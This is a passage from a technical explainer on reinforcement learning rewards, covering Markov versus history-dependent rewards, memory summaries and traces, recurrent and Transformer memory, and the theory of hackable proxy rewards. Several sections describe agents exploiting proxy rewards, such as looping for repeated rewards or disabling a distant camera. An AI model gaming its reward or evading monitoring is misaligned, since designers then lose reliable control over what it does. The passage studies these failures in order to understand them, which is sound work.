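J(11) = [r(L,1) + γr(R,1)]/(1 − γ²)
J(22) = [r(L,2) + γr(R,2)]/(1 − γ²).

The first two returns contain the same four rewards as the last two, with the same weights, so

J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22).

If 12 and 21 each earned more than both 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of the four rewards. The same sum rules out the corresponding order over policies and over two-step trajectories.

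Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't let a Markov reward make policies 12 and 21 better than 11 and 22, the two the designer rejects. Here 12 means taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Any policy that isn't optimal can be changed in a single state to give a policy at least as good from every state. Changing 12 in one state gives 11 or 22, so if 12 isn't optimal, a rejected policy is at least as good. The same is true of 21. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so 11 and 22 are optimal as well.

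Letting the reward depend on the agent's previous action solves the problem. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one, policies 12 and 21 earn a discounted return of 19 with γ = 0.95, and policies 11 and 22 earn nothing. The policy still needs no memory, because it can choose each action from the current state alone.

### How common such tasks are

Abel and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which an agent on a grid should pick one direction and always move that way. Four policies do this ("always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down"), and no memoryless reward makes all four better than every other policy.

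Another of their examples, which is less troubling, requires a reward that separates two policies differing only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can do this, with or without history, because the two policies produce the same runs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, which leaves no reason to rank these two differently.

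For a known, finite environment, an algorithm can check whether a memoryless reward exists for a task. Each requirement that one policy earn more than another is a linear inequality in the rewards, because returns are sums of rewards weighted by discounted visit counts. Abel and colleagues solve these inequalities in polynomial time and obtain a suitable reward if there is one. A designer could use this to find out whether a task needs history before adding any, but would have to know the environment's transition probabilities and list the acceptable policies.

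Another experiment covered 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no memoryless reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. Because these sets were random, the results don't show how often a task that somebody wants would need history.

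A designer can also use several memoryless rewards instead of adding history. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the task above, the designer could count each action separately and require a minimum count for each. But a policy that chooses between the actions at random in every state would also meet both minimums, so this method separates wanted from unwanted policies only among deterministic ones.

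History-based languages are not always more expressive than memoryless rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering over policies in a two-state environment that reward machines and linear temporal logic can express but memoryless rewards can't. It also gives an ordering that memoryless rewards can express but linear temporal logic can't.

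### What a summary of the past has to predict

Once a reward depends on history, the agent needs some record of that history, though rarely all of it. A summary z of the history h is sufficient if it predicts the next reward and the next summary as well as the full history does. For every history and every action a,

E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a]
P(next summary | h, a) = P(next summary | z, a).

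For each action, two histories with the same summary z then have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next summary. This also holds at every later step, so the best achievable return is the same after both histories, and an optimal policy can use z alone.

Both conditions are necessary for this argument. Suppose K in the corridor gives a reward only on the third entry, and the summary contains the cell and a bit for "the next entry gives a reward". This summary predicts every immediate reward. But while the bit is 0, the agent can't tell whether the bit will become 1 after one more entry or two, so it can't work out whether the reward is worth the trip. Replacing the bit with a count of entries from 0 to 3 fixes this.

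*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) applies the same idea to problems where the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Its summaries must predict the set of possible pairs of cost and next summary to within a distance ε.

### The cost of an approximate summary

Learned summaries are never exact. Patil, Mahajan and Precup (2024), in *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*, bound the return an agent loses by relying on an approximate one. In their setting, the full state is available, but the policy acts on a compressed summary. The summary has to predict the reward and the next state, and a fixed update rule then gives the next summary from the old one, the action and the new state. They prove that

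Δ ≤ 2(ε + γδκ)/(1 − γ).

- Δ is the largest difference, over all histories, between the best achievable return and the return of the policy based on the summary.
- ε is the largest error in the predicted reward.
- δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, by a chosen measure of distance.
- κ measures how strongly errors in those probabilities can affect the estimated value of the next summary.
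- γ is the discount factor. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over the effective horizon.

The factor of 2 appears because errors can make the chosen action look better than it is and the best action look worse.

For one common measure of distance, Patil and colleagues replace κ with the range of the predicted rewards:

Δ ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ × range/(1 − γ)².

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the summary assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. Then δ = 0.02, because δ counts both the excess probability on the wrong states and the shortfall on the right ones. The reward error contributes 0.4 to the bound and the state error contributes 7.6. Together they allow a loss of up to 8, which is 40 per cent of the maximum of 20 that any policy can earn. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the calculation suggests that a summary's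 errors about the next state can matter more than its errors about the current reward.

The errors ε and δ are worst cases over all histories, whereas training usually reduces an average error. A summary can be accurate on typical runs and badly wrong on unusual ones. For example, Early's reward model began to treat a long wait in the treasure zone as evidence of having the key. An agent that maximises return may learn to produce those unusual runs.

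Patil and colleagues also show that memory can make up for limited information about the current state. In their example, two of four states give a reward of −1, one gives 1, and one gives a large penalty. Every action leads to one of two next states, each with probability 0.5. A policy that has no memory and receives only a two-valued label for the current state can't avoid the penalty. If the policy remembers the previous state and action, only two current states are possible, and a two-valued label can distinguish them. With a known starting state, the policy can then act as well as if it saw the state directly.

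### When the last m observations are enough

The simplest summary is a window of the last m observations and the actions between them. It is sufficient if it predicts the expected reward and the next observation as well as the full history does. The next window is the current one with the newest step added and the oldest dropped, so predicting the next observation also predicts the next window. An optimal policy therefore never needs a longer memory than the larger of the two memory lengths that Ni and colleagues define for the reward and the environment.

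An optimal policy may need much less history than the condition requires. In a task called Repeat First, the agent sees a symbol at the start and has to keep repeating it for up to 831 steps. The reward depends on the first observation throughout, so the condition requires a window as long as the run. But Ni and colleagues put the policy's memory length at 2. The agent only has to repeat its last action, provided it got the symbol right at the start.

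In *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025), Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade mention a related condition, multi-step decodability, under which the last few observations reveal the hidden state. They note that guarantees for windows of recent observations often rest on assumptions that fail in practice, for example when there are many more hidden states than observations.

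### Windows, traces and recurrent networks

The T-maze is a standard task in which a short window fails. The agent sees a signal at the start, such as a red or green tile, then walks down a corridor and must turn up or down at the end depending on the signal. The corridor looks the same everywhere, so once the window no longer includes the first tile, the agent can't tell which way to turn.

A long enough window solves this in principle, but a learner that treats every possible window as a separate case soon has too many. With four possible observations, there are about a million windows of length 10 and about a trillion of length 20.

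Eberhard and colleagues propose a memory trace instead. It is a running average in which older observations count for less:

zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ.

Here yₜ is the current observation, written as a list with a 1 for what the agent sees and 0 for everything else, and 0 ≤ λ < 1. After n more steps, an observation has a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ. If the junction is seven steps from the start, the first tile has a weight of 0.004 with λ = 1/2 and 0.049 with λ = 7/8. At 99 steps, the weight is about 10⁻³⁰ with λ = 1/2 and 0.0037 with λ = 0.99.

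Even a tiny weight preserves the information in principle. Eberhard and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two different finite histories never have the same trace if λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. But to use that information, a policy would have to respond to a difference of 10⁻³⁰ in its input. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) compares this to zooming in on the trace, and explains that learning is feasible only if we limit how far the learned function can zoom.

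Mathematically, this limit is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With λ = (k − 1)/k for a corridor of length k, the first tile's weight at the junction shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so the Lipschitz constant has to grow only in proportion to k. For four observations, the bound on the complexity of learning then grows as k³. Doubling the corridor multiplies this bound by eight, whereas with windows it squares the number of cases.

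For λ below 1/2, Eberhard and colleagues find that windows and traces are equivalent up to constant factors. Traces have an advantage only when forgetting is slower and most differences between histories don't matter. These results concern estimating returns from recorded runs, not learning a policy.

They also trained agents in the T-maze with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 50 training runs per setting. One group received a window as long as the corridor, and another received the current observation and a trace with λ = (k − 1)/k. The agents with traces did better in long corridors, where the window made the network's input very large. Both groups' memory settings were based on the corridor's length, so choosing them this way requires knowing in advance how long the agent must remember.

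A recurrent network can learn which information to keep. In principle, it needs to store only one bit for the T-maze, however long the corridor is. Eberhard and colleagues didn't test a recurrent network, but Ni and colleagues tested LSTMs and Transformers on their own version of the maze.

| Memory | What the policy receives | What happens in longer corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Window | the last m observations | m has to reach back to the start |
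| Memory trace | a fading average of all observations | the signal fades as 1/k if λ is set for the corridor |
| LSTM | a vector with a learned update rule | trained agents began to fail at 250 steps |
| Transformer | all observations so far, with learned weights | trained agents succeeded at up to 1,500 steps |

At 250 steps, the LSTM agents did worse than the best memoryless policy, which guesses at the junction. An LSTM could store the bit for that long, so the failure came from training. The Transformer also received a window, which covered the whole run, but it learned which observations to use. The two mazes had different rewards and training algorithms, so the results don't directly rank traces against networks.

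However, transformers usually learned more slowly than LSTMs on simulated robot tasks with hidden speeds or positions, where the agent needs only a short memory.

### Remembering a signal and learning to look for it

In the maze above, the agent sees the signal whatever it does, and it learns to walk down the corridor from a small penalty for falling behind schedule. The only other thing it has to learn is to remember the signal. Ni and colleagues then moved the signal one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step left to see it before walking right. It can skip this step without an immediate penalty.

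An agent that skips the signal gets an average return of 0.5 by guessing, and one that looks at it can get 1, but the difference appears only at the last step. Both LSTMs and Transformers failed when the corridor required a credit assignment length of 250, because they didn't learn that the first step led to the higher reward at the end. The Transformers' failure wasn't due to poor memory or to not reaching the junction, since they had already shown that they could remember for much longer and they did reach it.

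This task had no discounting. With γ = 0.95, the extra 0.5 at the end of a 250-step corridor would be worth about 0.000001 at the start, which would make the problem even harder.

Transformers helped over medium distances of about 100 steps, and adding layers helped further. But four layers were no better than two, and neither solved the long version. Results were similar on a task with pictures, in which the agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches a door.

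Another of their tasks shows that the size of the reward also affects whether an agent uses its memory. The agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples, and then earns a bonus for choosing the door with the same colour. As the apple phase gets longer, the bonus becomes a smaller share of the total reward. When that phase lasted more than 120 steps, Transformers collected more apples than LSTMs but chose the right door only slightly more often, at a rate not much above the one-third expected from guessing.

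These results are from 2023 and come from fairly small networks trained from scratch for at most 10 million steps. In the 2026 experiments on MysteryPath, the game with an invisible path, adding a small reward for each step of progress also helped agents without any change to their memory. That reward shortened the delay, but it also made useful actions easier to discover, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

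The same weakness can hide a slow exploit, because an agent that can't connect its first step to a reward 250 steps later probably won't learn to disable a distant camera either.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A sufficient summary lets the agent earn as much of the written reward as possible, but doesn't make that reward correct. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can follow any memoryless policy, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

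A single choice among three rooms is enough to show why. Suppose the proxy gives rooms B and C the same score, although C is better.

| Choice | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| A or C, with equal probability | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the agent always picks one room, no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward, and the only flaw is that the proxy does not reflect a difference in true reward. But switching from the random choice in the last row to room B raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.

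The general proof again uses discounted visit counts. If a policy gives every action a nonzero chance, small changes to it can shift these counts in every direction the environment allows. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state
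- both rewards are memoryless, and the agent maximises expected discounted return
- the set of policies includes all small variations of at least one policy

They assume nothing else about how the environment behaves. The last condition still holds if we consider only policies close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, so neither restriction avoids the theorem. It fails for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the reward does. The proxy for the three rooms is an example. Training usually adjusts random policies gradually, though, so it rarely stays within a finite set.

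### Does the theorem cover rewards that depend on history?

Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem only for memoryless rewards, but it extends to history-dependent rewards if we add to the state whatever history either reward depends on. Both rewards are then memoryless, and the theorem applies to policies that observe the enlarged state, provided the set of enlarged states is finite and excludes combinations that can't occur.

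Another argument in the same paper, about policies with memory, applies even more broadly. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant, some policy must be best under both and another worst under both. An agent can flip a biased coin at the start of a run to choose which of these two policies to follow throughout, so its expected return under each reward is a weighted average of the two policies' returns.

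Any other policy π has the same proxy return as the coin policy that picks the best policy with some probability α, and the same true return as the coin policy that picks it with some probability β. If α is smaller than β, a coin policy with a probability between them earns more than π under the proxy but less under the true reward, so the pair is hackable after all. If α is larger, both comparisons reverse and the pair is still hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

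The argument doesn't require memoryless rewards. It needs only policies that can remember the coin, and returns that average in the usual way.

Suppose both rewards in the corridor depend on history. The proxy gives 1 for the first entry into K and 5 for G. The true reward gives 5 for G if the agent has already visited K, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| K, then G | 5.51 | 4.51 |
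| Straight to G | 5 | 0 |
| Half the runs K, then G; half shuttle for ever | 3.26 | 2.26 |

Both rewards have the same best policy, but the pair is still hackable. Moving from the last row to the middle one raises the proxy return by 1.74 and reduces the true return to zero. An agent that stops training at 5 earns more than 90 per cent of the best proxy return but no true return.

An agent that fully maximised the proxy in the table would do exactly what the designer intended, even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. They suggest measuring how much true return an agent can lose, or how likely training is to reach the policies that make the reward hackable.

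If the reward depends on the enlarged state but the policy doesn't observe the added part, the agent can follow fewer policies, and the theorem may not apply. Withholding information can therefore protect a reward from exploitation, as with the simulated users, but in other tasks it also deprives the agent of information it needs.

### Too little history or the wrong measurement

Some rewards fail because they depend on too little history. Suppose the corridor's agent can also wait in M, and entering K gives a reward of 1 if the agent hasn't entered it in the previous 20 steps. An agent that enters K every 21 steps has a return of 1/(1 − γ²¹). With γ = 0.95, this is 1.52, less than the 5.51 for going to K and then to G. With γ = 0.995, returning to K yields 10.0 and going to G yields 5.95, so the agent does better by never finishing. Replacing the 20-step window with a bit that permanently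 records the first visit removes this exploit at any discount factor.

Other rewards fail even with a perfect record of past events. If each target in the boat race gave points only once per run, the boat would have no reason to keep circling in the lagoon, but it would still earn nothing for finishing the race. The designer would have to add a reward for finishing, which could be calculated from the game's record of events.

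The hardest failures occur when the record doesn't contain what the designer cares about. Suppose one run ends with a plug fully inserted and another ends with it slightly loose, but a camera produces the same images in both. Any reward that depends only on those images, however many it uses, must give the two runs the same return. Longer windows, recurrent networks and reward machines all work from the same record, so none can distinguish the runs. The designer needs a different measurement, such as a test of whether current flows through the plug.
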